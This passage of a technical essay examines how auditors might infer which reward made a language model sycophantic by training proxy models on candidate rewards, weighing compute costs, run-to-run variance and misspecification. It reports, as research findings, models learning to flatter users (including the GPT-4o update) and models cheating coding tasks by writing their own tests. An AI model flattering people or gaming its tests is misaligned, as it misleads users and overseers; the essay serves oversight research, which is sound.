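If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the small version costs between $2,000 and $17,000, which a university group could pay. The large version costs between $5 million and $43 million, and few organisations other than the developers would spend that on one audit.

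### What real runs have cost

Published experiments tend to use far more compute than the small version of the test. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. Their runs comparing one design choice with another took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, later comparisons took 16,000, and the longest run took 100,000. Even 150 of the shortest runs would take at least 525,000 GPU-hours, more than their whole study. These experiments use more compute mainly because the model's responses are longer. Simulating how a model came to flatter people in short answers therefore takes much less compute than simulating how a reasoning model came to cheat on long problems.

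Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on H200 GPUs to study three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured their budgets in responses because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will write during training. The T in the cost formula is therefore a forecast and may differ between candidates. For example, simulating a reward that favours long answers takes more compute as the run goes on.

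Repeating a frontier run at full size takes too much computation for most purposes. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the computation used to pretrain it. About 27 repetitions would use as much computation as the pretraining, and 150 would use more than five times as much. Reinforcement learning may well take a higher percentage for later models, since OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

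DeepSeek published its figures, but OpenAI, as Khatri and colleagues point out, released no details of how it trained o1. An outsider who audits such a model has to guess its size, the number and length of its training responses, the algorithm, β and the reward. Each guess can multiply the computation needed. Trying three learning rates for each of the three values of β would raise the number of runs from 150 to 450. The length of the run is an exception, because the investigator can save copies of a proxy during training and test each of them. A developer that knows its own settings would need only 50 runs, so disclosing β and the learning rate to an outside auditor could save more computation than most of the technical shortcuts.

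### Stopping runs early

Investigators could save a lot if the first part of a run showed how the rest would go. Khatri and colleagues found that, for stable training methods, it often does. They describe the average score R after an amount of computation C by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model's score levelled off at around 65 per cent.

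The ceiling also cannot be estimated reliably until a run is long enough for the score to start levelling off, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 paper by Shen, Li and colleagues, points out. Their runs, which trained small models to solve chess puzzles, mostly stopped before that. They used a straight line instead, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score, so the line can't be used to predict where the score will stop rising.

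A larger difficulty is that these curves predict the wrong quantity for this test. Khatri and colleagues predicted the share of held-out maths problems that a model would solve after training on similar problems. The equivalent in a flattery audit is how much of the candidate reward the proxy will earn. But the investigator needs to know how the proxy will behave on the test prompts, including in ways that the reward does not score.

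Recent evidence suggests that such side effects are harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems and another on maths with some coding. They fitted curves to scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The curves predicted maths scores and averages over many benchmarks well, but often predicted coding and planning scores poorly. Flattery is measured differently from these benchmarks, so its curve might be smoother or rougher. An investigator who wants to stop early should first run a few proxies to the end to check that early results predict later ones.

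The same problem arises if the investigator saves compute by starting every candidate and dropping the ones that look weak. Suppose the investigator pauses all 150 runs after 100 steps, keeps the three best of the ten candidates, and completes only their 45 runs. This takes 33,000 steps instead of 75,000, a saving of 56 per cent.

But a run that looks weak early may end up closest to the target. In Khatri and colleagues' fitted values, a run with 768 responses per step had made about 70 per cent of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while one with 2,048 had made only about 15 per cent. The slower run had the higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.610. Cheng, Xie and colleagues similarly found that training with few responses to each prompt improved quickly and then levelled off lower.

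The same reversal could happen because some rewards change a model faster than others. After 100 steps, a proxy rewarded for agreement may already have changed, while one rewarded for tactful corrections may still look untrained because the reference model almost never writes them. If the developer kept a copy of the target from early in its training, the investigator can compare the two at the same stage, which removes much of the risk. Without that copy, it is safer to drop only the candidates whose proxies are moving away from the target.

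### Low-rank adapters

Investigators can also reduce the cost of each run by training only a small part of the network. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Training changes only the numbers in B and A. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W.

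Training with adapters mainly saves memory. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts, so training an 8-billion-parameter model can require well over 100 gigabytes. With adapters, the frozen parameters take up about 16 gigabytes and the rest is small, so the proxy can fit on one GPU. Switching the adapter off also restores the reference model, so the test doesn't require storing a second copy.

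The saving in operations is smaller. Training no longer has to calculate changes for the frozen parameters, which reduces it from about 6N to 4N operations per token. Generation and the reference model take as many operations as before, so the total falls from 10N to 8N. Sharing a GPU among many proxies may also save time, since they all use the same frozen parameters and the chip can read those once for all of them.

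Training only an adapter saves resources but limits how the proxy can change. An adapter may be enough to teach a model to agree more often, but the test also depends on how habits spread to other subjects, and a restricted update may spread them differently from a full one. If the developer trained all of the target's parameters, a mismatch between the proxy and the target could come from the adapter rather than the reward. Training one or two candidates both ways would show how much difference the adapter makes.

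### Interpolating between models

Many of the 150 runs differ only in β, and a search over mixtures of rewards adds many more that differ only in how the rewards are weighted. If the investigator varies the weights on agreement, praise and warmth in steps of 0.1, there are 66 mixtures. Interpolation replaces most of these runs. The investigator trains one proxy on each of the three rewards, then averages the proxies' parameters, weighted as in the mixture. To test each new mixture, the investigator only has to generate responses, with no further training.

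The formula for the best policy suggests why this might work. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for rewards R₁ and R₂ at the same β. For weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1,

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ ∝ π_ref · e^((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂)/β)

The right-hand side is the best policy for the mixed reward, so multiplying the probabilities of whole responses in this way gives the exact answer if both proxies have reached their best policies. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's responses are flattering, and training on one reward raises this to 80 per cent while training on another leaves it unchanged. An equal mixture would give 40 per cent, compared with a simple average of 45. Averaging the parameters only approximates this multiplication, and the approximation is likely to be better when the proxies have stayed close to the reference model.

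The same algebra applies to the penalty β. Combining a proxy trained at β with the reference model, using weights w and 1 − w, gives the best policy for a penalty of β/w. One run at the lowest β could therefore replace the runs at all three values, reducing the total from 150 runs to 50.

The drawback is serious because the algebra assumes that training reached the best policy, and an investigator willing to assume this could often reweight samples instead of training. Real training on a mixture may also develop differently from both separate runs, for example by reinforcing a response that scores fairly well on both rewards but best on neither. Interpolation is more useful for choosing which mixtures to try, so that the investigator can train real proxies on the few that come close to the target.

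### One policy for many rewards

A more radical way to reduce the computation is to train a single policy that takes the reward function as an input. Moon, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation*, did this for simulated people clicking on a moving target with a mouse. The agent's reward had four parts: a gain for hitting the target and penalties for missing, for effort and for time. The researchers wanted to infer the weights on these parts from people's behaviour.

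At the start of each training episode, the researchers drew new reward weights at random and gave them to the network along with the positions of the cursor and the target. They then rewarded the agent according to those weights. The network learned to act differently under different weights, so after training the researchers could change the weights and see the new behaviour without training it again.

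Moon and colleagues claim that this needs less than a thousandth of the computation of existing methods, but they appear to leave out the training of the shared policy. A search over 100 sets of weights took about four hours. Training a separate policy for each set, at around two days apiece, would have taken 4,800 hours, about 1,200 times as long. But the shared policy had first taken four to five days to train. Including that time still leaves a large saving, a factor of about 40 for one search and about 120 for the three they ran. The shared policy takes about as long to train as two or three separate ones, so it saves time when there are more sets of weights than that to test.

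The researchers checked the shared policy against seven separately trained ones. It accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in success rate among them and 93 per cent of the variation in completion time. The inferred rewards were also plausible, since people told to be accurate seemed to value a hit more, and time less, than people told to be fast.

For the fast group, however, the best-fitting weights were 2.5 for a hit and −12 for time, both at the edge of the range the policy was trained on, so the true best fit may lie outside it. Inference can also fail when the simulator is accurate. In a related experiment on people's perception and motor control, the shared policies matched separately trained ones even more closely, but the inferred level of motor noise had almost no relation to independent measurements, apparently because the noise had too little effect on how people clicked.

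Later work by the same lead author removes most of the search as well. In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee simulated users with many different characteristics and trained a second network to infer a probability distribution over those characteristics directly from behaviour. This takes one or two days of computation, after which each new person takes tens of milliseconds. They applied the method to 1,057 people typing on touchscreens. The method still needs one policy that covers all the characteristics, because generating the training examples would otherwise require a new policy for each simulated user.

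Both papers study simulated computer users, and neither tests a language model. The 2022 paper says it is unclear how well its network would work with larger sets of actions. Its agent chose among 50 actions, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Language models can take reward weights as an input, and developers have used this to let people adjust a model's style after training. But using such a model to infer what another model was trained on would need the same kind of check against separately trained proxies.

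If the weights appear in the prompt as words, such as "agreement 0.7", a pretrained model may respond to the meaning of the words, and the investigator would be measuring how well it follows instructions. Arbitrary codes would avoid this. All the candidates also share one training run, so if that run goes wrong, every candidate's result is affected. A single run also cannot show how often a given reward would produce a match. The investigator would have to train several shared policies with different seeds, which would reduce the saving.

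Amortised inference makes sense only for someone with many models to examine, because the second network must be retrained whenever the reference model, the set of candidate rewards or the set of test prompts changes. An outsider with only one model to test would gain little, but a developer could use the network to check hundreds of saved copies from its own training runs.

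## How random variation between runs limits the test

Training the same model twice on the same reward with the same settings produces two different models, because each run depends on random choices. *WinDOM* (2026) describes three such runs, in which the random seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and the sampling of its responses.

Chance differences in which responses a run samples can have lasting effects. A proxy trained for 500 steps, with 512 responses per step, generates 256,000 responses. If the reference model writes a tactful correction once in every 250,000 responses on average, about 36 per cent of runs will never sample one and so cannot reinforce it. In other runs, one may appear early and the habit may spread. The same reward could therefore produce a tactful proxy and a blunt target.

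### Why more responses cannot replace more runs

Testing a finished model also adds noise, because the model answers differently each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on maths problems, with no training in between. On tests of 30 and 40 questions, scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They report these figures as standard deviations, but the largest are probably gaps between the best and worst scores, because answering each of 30 questions once can hardly give a standard deviation above 9 points. Averaging at least ten repetitions made the results much steadier. Moving a model to a different computing cluster also changed its average by up to 8 points, so an investigator should test the target and the proxies on the same machines.

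Noise from responses shrinks as the investigator samples more of them, but differences between training runs remain. If S proxies train on a candidate reward, each with its own seed, and each then gives n responses, the variance of the candidate's estimated mean is

σ²_run/S + σ²_response/(S·n)

σ_run is the standard deviation of the true rate across runs, and σ_response is the standard deviation of single responses from one model. For a yes-or-no statistic near 50 per cent, σ_response is about 50 percentage points. The table uses that value and an invented σ_run of 8 points.

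| Seeds | Responses per proxy | Variance from runs | Variance from responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 64 | 6.25 | 8.4 points |
| 1 | 40,000 | 64 | 0.06 | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 400 | 12.8 | 1.25 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 40,000 | 12.8 | 0.01 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 3.2 | 1.25 | 2.1 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many responses from five proxies, each trained with a different seed, barely improves the estimate. Spreading the original 2,000 responses over 20 proxies nearly halves the error, but each extra proxy requires a full training run.

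The formula treats the prompts as fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variance due to differences between prompts from variance due to sampling answers. If a model agrees with users 90 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 10 per cent on the rest, 64 per cent of the variance comes from the prompts. When every model answers the same prompts equally often, σ_response excludes that part and falls from 50 percentage points to 30, but the result then applies only to those prompts.

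Using the same set of seeds for every candidate reward can also help an investigator measure the gap between two candidates more precisely. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version of it, using the same three seeds for both. At 1.5 billion parameters, each method's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point between seeds. The modified version's advantage was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of less than 0.2, because a seed that was good for one method tended to be good for the other. Sharing seeds would not remove the effect of chance on the target model's own run.

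### The target model is only one run

With unlimited proxies, an investigator would know exactly how the runs on each candidate reward are distributed, but the target would still be a single run. Consider two equally likely candidates whose runs follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and let d be the gap between their averages in units of that standard deviation. The best rule is to choose the candidate whose average is nearer to the target. It fails when the target has landed more than halfway towards the wrong average, which happens with probability

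Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If runs vary by 8 points and the candidates' averages are 54 and 62 per cent, d is 1 and the investigator will choose wrongly 31 per cent of the time.

Having few proxies adds to the error, because the investigator has to estimate the averages.

| Gap d | Error with 1 proxy per reward | With 5 | With unlimited proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
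| 1 | 42% | 34% | 31% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

Five proxies per reward already come close to the limit. The runs may not follow a bell curve, though, and more proxies would help check whether they do. In Navigation World, for example, one reward led agents along several different routes.

These error rates are averages over everywhere the target might land. With d = 2, a target exactly at one candidate's average favours that candidate by about 7.4 to 1, while a target midway between the two favours neither. Giving the odds is therefore more informative than just naming the likelier candidate.

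A developer could lower the limit by training several models on the real reward. Four such models would double d, since the average of four runs varies half as much as one run. Checkpoints from a single run are a poor substitute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring noise from a run's last few checkpoints, because repeating large runs with new seeds is too expensive. Averaging those checkpoints removes late fluctuations, but they all share the effects of chance early in the run. A developer could also disclose the order of the target's training prompts. If the proxies trained on the same prompts in the same order, prompt order would no longer add to the differences between them and the target.

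Measuring several behaviours can help too. If the statistics vary independently between runs on the same reward, their gaps combine as

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

so four statistics with a gap of 1 each give a combined gap of 2 and reduce the error from 31 to 16 per cent. But agreeing with false claims, praising bad poems and endorsing weak business plans will probably rise and fall together. A run that happened to become unusually flattering would score high on all three, and measuring it three times would not reveal that it was unusual.

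For k statistics with the same gap d₁ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the combined gap is

d = d₁ · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.8 and d₁ = 1, four statistics give a gap of only 1.08, and an unlimited number would give 1.12. The error would be 29 per cent in both cases.

Correlated statistics help if the candidates move them in opposite directions. Suppose agreement and praise usually rise together from run to run, with a correlation of 0.8, but one candidate produces more agreement and the other more praise. With gaps of 1 standard deviation in opposite directions, the combined gap is 3.2 standard deviations and the error drops to about 6 per cent. The correlation must be measured across runs on the same reward, so estimating it takes many seeds. Ten statistics have 45 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from five proxies.

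### How much repeated runs differ

Researchers who repeat reinforcement learning runs usually measure accuracy, and their runs tend to agree closely. *The Illusion of Diversity* and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) report repeated runs on maths problems. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports them for coding, and *SD-Search* (2026) for questions that a model answers using a search engine.

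| Source | Training | Runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | GRPO, 1.5B and 7B parameters | 3 each | 0.46 and 0.44 points |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | GRPO and a variant of PPO | 3 each | about 0.4 points for both |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | reinforcement learning on code, 7B and 32B | 3 per setting | 0.7–1.0 and at most 0.5 points |
| *SD-Search* | two search models | 5 each | 0.8 points for both |

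Khatri and colleagues ran their main method three times and estimated a margin of error of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, for its ceiling. Some of the variation in such figures comes from testing rather than training. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), where models learn from their own outputs, three training runs differed by about 0.3 points, while repeated tests of a single model had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

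Three runs are very few for estimating a spread. If results are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so an estimate of 0.5 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3 points. With ten runs, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

These runs were rewarded for accuracy, so training pushed all of them towards the same result. Behaviour that the reward affects less directly can vary far more. *QLPO* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Their accuracy averaged 68.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their response length averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or 12 per cent of the average. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, at least one breakdown of failures by type varied by 3.3 points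 between seeds.

Supervised fine-tuning can show the same contrast. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form varied more, at 10, 41 and 3 per cent. *SD-Search* describes reinforcement learning as more variable than supervised training, but the standard deviations of its average scores are nearly the same, at 0.8 and 0.7 points respectively.

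In a flattery audit, two candidate rewards may not have the same spread. A reward for agreement would push all its proxies towards agreeing, whereas under a reward for warmth, agreement would be a side effect and might vary a lot. Suppose agreement averages 62 per cent with a spread of 2 points under the agreement reward, and 50 per cent with a spread of 10 under the warmth reward. A target at 57 per cent then favours the warmth reward by about 3.6 to 1, even though it is closer to the agreement reward's average, because runs on the agreement reward rarely stray that far from it.

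In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) ran the experiment closest to the proposed test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward was given for correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They used three random seeds for each reward. To measure how much the decisions depended on the reasoning, they took the share of decisions that changed when they replaced the reasoning with filler, and subtracted the share that changed when they only cut the reasoning short.

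| Reward | Dependence in each of the three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046, −0.070, 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | 0.080, 0.110, 0.063 | 0.084 |

Tests on individual examples found a statistically significant effect in every run, including the one where the effect was negative. Someone who had trained only that run would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the first reward, with apparent confidence. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that researchers should count training runs rather than individual responses.

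Their results give d a value of about 0.8, which implies an error rate of 34 per cent even with unlimited proxies. An investigator would need about 23 runs per reward to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size between the averages at the usual 5 per cent significance level. These figures are only a rough guide, because six runs are too few to estimate d precisely and the two spreads look unequal.

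The largest set of repeated runs on a safety-related behaviour comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. They trained models on coding tasks with a loophole that let a model write its own tests, and recorded the step at which at least half of its responses cheated. For a 4-billion-parameter model, they ran ten seeds of each of eight training recipes, which differed in learning rate, prompt order or number of responses per prompt. They repeatedly split the ten runs into halves and used one half's median to predict the other's. The predictions were off by 23.5 per cent on average, and by 45 per cent for one recipe. Another recipe had no error, apparently because its runs never reached the threshold, and leaving it out raises the average to 27 per cent. Rankings of the recipes based on five runs were also only moderately accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

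Different runs sometimes give similar results on cheating. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), cheating increased in all five GRPO runs, from 56 per cent of responses to an average of 98 per cent. Cheating was already common before training, so no run depended on the model discovering it by chance.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied whether supervised fine-tuning on insecure code makes models give harmful answers to unrelated prompts. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds and three with only one, so a study with a single seed could have reached a different conclusion about a quarter of the models. However, when only one seed gives a significant effect, the two effects may differ only slightly. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the two seeds gave effects of 0.99 and 2.06 on a ten-point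 scale.

The base model also adds variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 150 small models refused harmful requests after the same supervised and DPO safety training. Differences in pretraining data accounted for 49 per cent of the variation, separate pretraining runs on the same data for 32 per cent, and the seed of the safety training for 19 per cent. If an investigator's proxies all start from one base model that is not the target's, repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds will not average out that base model's peculiarities.

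### Errors from trying many candidates and statistics

An investigator who tests enough explanations will eventually find one that fits by luck. If ten wrong candidates each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Trying 20 statistics under the same assumptions raises the chance of at least one false match to 64 per cent. In practice the results are partly linked because every comparison uses the same target, so an unusual target may make several wrong candidates look good at once.

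The winning candidate's score will also overstate how well it fits. If ten candidates fit equally badly, the best-scoring one will on average appear about 1.5 standard errors closer to the target than it is. Training new proxies on the winner with fresh seeds removes this bias, but not the error from random variation in the target's own training run.

The standard correction for testing many candidates is to require stronger evidence against each one, but the number of proxies needed grows quickly. Without assuming a bell curve, the strongest evidence S proxies can give on one statistic is that the target lies beyond all of them in a given direction. If the candidate is right, this happens by chance with probability 1/(S + 1). Ten proxies therefore cannot bring the probability below 9 per cent, and reaching 5 per cent takes 19. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold among ten candidates leaves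 0.5 per cent for each, which would take 199 proxies per candidate.

Choosing the statistics, their weights and the tolerance before looking at the target avoids much of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein give an example of the effect of choosing afterwards. The researchers who first reported the effect of insecure code found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Chang and colleagues wrote down each prediction, and how they would interpret the result, before running the experiment.

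An investigator who cannot choose good prompts in advance can split the data, using one set of prompts to find those on which the candidates differ and a held-out set to compare the candidates with the target. Chang and colleagues similarly split repeated responses. They used half of a model's responses to find the prompts on which it most often failed to refuse, then scored it on the other half, so that chance results that influenced the choice of prompts did not also count toward the score.

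### Trying the method on known rewards

The most direct way to measure the whole procedure's error rate is to test it on models whose training reward is known. The investigator can begin by setting one proxy aside, treating it as the target, and inferring its reward from the rest, which requires no extra training. Ten candidate rewards with five seeds each allow 50 such trials. If the investigator infers the right reward in 40 of them, the procedure's estimated accuracy is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 67 to 89.

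Mendi and Bent's six runs are a small example. Choosing the reward with the nearer average gives the right answer for five of them and misclassifies the run with a dependence of 0.110 under the first reward. In two of the five correct cases, the chosen average is nearer by less than 0.01. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because guessing would get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time.

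Deng and colleagues ran a larger trial in the other direction, predicting behaviour from known training recipes. Their simulator tracks only the probability of correct, cheating and other responses to each prompt, and learns from real runs how each batch of responses changes those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model, simulated each of the eight recipes 100 times, and compared the results with real runs held out of the fitting. The simulator's predictions of each recipe's median were off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation was 0.85, both better than the figures for five real runs. Part of the five-run error comes from noise in the runs used for checking, but the result suggests that a good model of training can make better use of a few runs than taking their median does. All the recipes in this comparison shared one reward, so the trial did not test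 whether such a simulator could distinguish between rewards.

Trials with an investigator's own proxies are easier than the real task because the right reward is always on the list. The investigator should also remove the right reward in some trials and count how often the procedure rejects every remaining candidate. A separate team could make the trials harder by training models on rewards it keeps secret, with settings the investigator has to guess.

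## When the simulated training differs from the real training

A proxy can behave differently from the target model because the candidate reward is wrong or because the investigator trained the proxy differently. A difference in training can also make the wrong reward look right. The coding agent earned 10 points for a patch that passed the tests and 4 for asking for help. It learned to submit patches because half of them passed, so submitting earned 5 points on average. If only 30 per cent pass in the investigator's simulated tasks, submitting earns 3 points on average, so a proxy trained on the true reward learns to ask for help, and the investigator rejects that reward. If a perverse reward gave 10 points for failing the tests instead, submitting would earn 7 points on average, so a proxy trained on it would submit patches, as the target does.

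### What the simulation has to reproduce

The investigator needs the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started, the training prompts, the algorithm and its settings, the order of the training stages, and the mixture of rewards.

Training prompts matter because they determine which behaviours a reward can reinforce. If users' claims are true in 95 per cent of the prompts, a reward for agreement rarely reinforces agreement with false ones. A proxy trained with the same reward on mostly false claims will probably agree with false claims far more often.

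Developers often train in several stages, perhaps rewarding helpfulness first and caution later. Suppose both stages use the same prompts and reach their best policies, and each stage's KL penalty measures the distance from the model that entered that stage. Applying the formula for the best policy twice gives

π ∝ π_ref · e^(R₁/β₁ + R₂/β₂)

In this ideal case, the order of the stages makes no difference. But an investigator who simulates only the second stage, starting from the original reference model, leaves out R₁ and may attribute R₁'s effects to R₂. If the second stage's penalty instead measures the distance from the original reference model, the best policy for that stage does not depend on R₁. The order also matters when stages stop early, because the second stage can reinforce only what the model still writes after the first.

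The developer, an outside auditor and the public can find out very different amounts about all this.

| What to reproduce | Developer | Auditor with access | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Has it | Could train from it on the developer's machines | Only if the developer releases it |
| Prompts | Has them, if it kept records | Could see a sample | Usually a general description at most |
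| Algorithm and settings | Has the records | Could see them in confidence | Sometimes the algorithm's name |
| Order of stages | Knows it | Could see it in confidence | Often a rough outline |
| Mixture of rewards | Knows the weights, but perhaps not what each reward model favours | Could score responses with each reward model | Rarely anything |

The auditor's column describes what a developer could share, but it may share much less. A developer that wants to keep its settings secret could still run the simulations itself. The auditor would send the developer a candidate reward and a set of test prompts, and the developer would send back the proxies' responses.

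For a few open models, anyone can fill in most of the table. The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025 with their post-training data, code and checkpoints from successive stages. Investigators could rehearse the test on such models, with one team hiding the last stage's reward from another. These models' reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct answers and following precise instructions, so a rehearsal would reveal less about rewards for flattery. Many other models with public weights, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, came without their post-training data.

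### A developer's own diagnosis

Even a developer with all the records may have trouble saying which reward caused a behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

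The formula for the best policy shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery, user ratings add 2, and β is 0.5. Training on the main reward alone would reduce flattery from 20 per cent of the reference model's responses to about 3 per cent. If the developer instead gives the main reward 60 per cent of the weight and user ratings 40 per cent, flattery earns 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2, or 0.2 points, and its share rises to 27 per cent. An investigator who looked only for a reward that favours flattery would find the user ratings but miss how much the outcome depends on the main reward's weight.

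OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. The company called its later diagnosis an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model with individual changes left out.

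That experiment would simulate the training run under the best possible conditions, since OpenAI had the starting model, the data and the settings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that changes that each looked beneficial had together caused the flattery, so adding each change alone might have produced none. Testing every combination of three changes would have taken eight versions of the training, or 40 runs with five seeds per version.

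### When no candidate is right

An investigator with less information will often list only wrong combinations of reward and training settings. The calculation can still assign a very high probability to one of them.

Suppose the target agrees with false claims in 62 per cent of its responses. Proxies trained on candidate A average 50 per cent and those trained on candidate B average 45, both with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the results of the runs follow bell curves, the target's result is about 3,000 times as likely under A as under B. Yet it is four standard deviations from A's average, and a run on A would differ from that average by so much only about once in 16,000 times. Both explanations fit the result badly, but the odds don't show this because they only compare A with B.

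Almost no runs would pass a tight tolerance, which is a warning in itself. If an investigator loosened the tolerance until some runs passed, they would lose that warning and accept almost nothing but A.

*Model Misspecification in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2020) analyses what happens when no setting of a simulator can reproduce the data. Plain acceptance and rejection settles on the setting whose statistics come closest to those of the data. A common refinement, which uses regression to correct the accepted draws for their remaining discrepancy, can settle on a completely different setting, so disagreement between the two methods is a sign that the simulator is wrong. Which setting is closest also depends on the statistics and weights the investigator chose, so two investigators with the same proxies could select different settings.

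A simpler check is to compare the target's distance from the winning candidate's proxies with those proxies' distances from one another. If the target is much further away, either the candidate reward or the simulated training is wrong. The investigator can then rerun the leading candidates with other plausible settings. If the ranking changes, they need to find out the real setting before drawing a conclusion.

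Skalse and Abate's 2023 theoretical analysis of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited data, helps to show which errors matter. An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. One who assumes noisy optimality can still infer a reward with the right best policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. But to recover how the reward ranks all policies, including bad ones, the observer must know the formula for the noise and can be wrong only about its temperature, which determines how often the agent makes mistakes.

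A year later, Skalse and Abate measured the size of the errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They used a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the agent's discount, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. The same holds for any error about how the environment responds to actions.

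A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion about what an agent wants. Suppose an agent can earn 900 points by answering at once, or 1,000 points one step later by looking up a source first. The agent multiplies rewards by 0.89 for each step of delay, so it values the later reward at 890 and answers at once. An investigator who assumes a factor of 0.9 values both options at 900, and can explain the choice only by supposing that the agent dislikes looking things up. If the agent's factor were 0.91, the same investigator would conclude that it likes looking things up. This problem affects agents that act over many steps, not chatbots scored on a single response.

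These are worst-case results. The proofs need pairs of rewards that look the same under one discount or environment and very different under another, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might exclude such pairs. A short list of candidates, such as agreement, praise and warmth, restricts the rewards severely, so simulation may avoid the worst of the problem, but the true reward has to be on the list.

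An investigator who simulates training on the true reward with the wrong β can end up rejecting that reward. The error matters less when an observer infers the reward instead, because a wrong temperature then only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

### Experiments with the wrong learning process

Two experiments in small simulated worlds suggest how bad the errors are in practice. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) used a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares, each worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4. Each of the 25 possible rewards had a prior probability of 4 per cent. Some agents were noisily optimal from the start, while others began knowing nothing and improved by Q-learning. An observer watched 181 journeys and updated the probability of each reward.

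When the observer mistook a learner for an experienced agent, or the reverse, it ended up giving the true reward a probability of barely above 4 per cent on average, having learned almost nothing from the agent's journeys. If the agent was a learner, its later journeys misled the observer less, because by then it behaved almost like an experienced agent.

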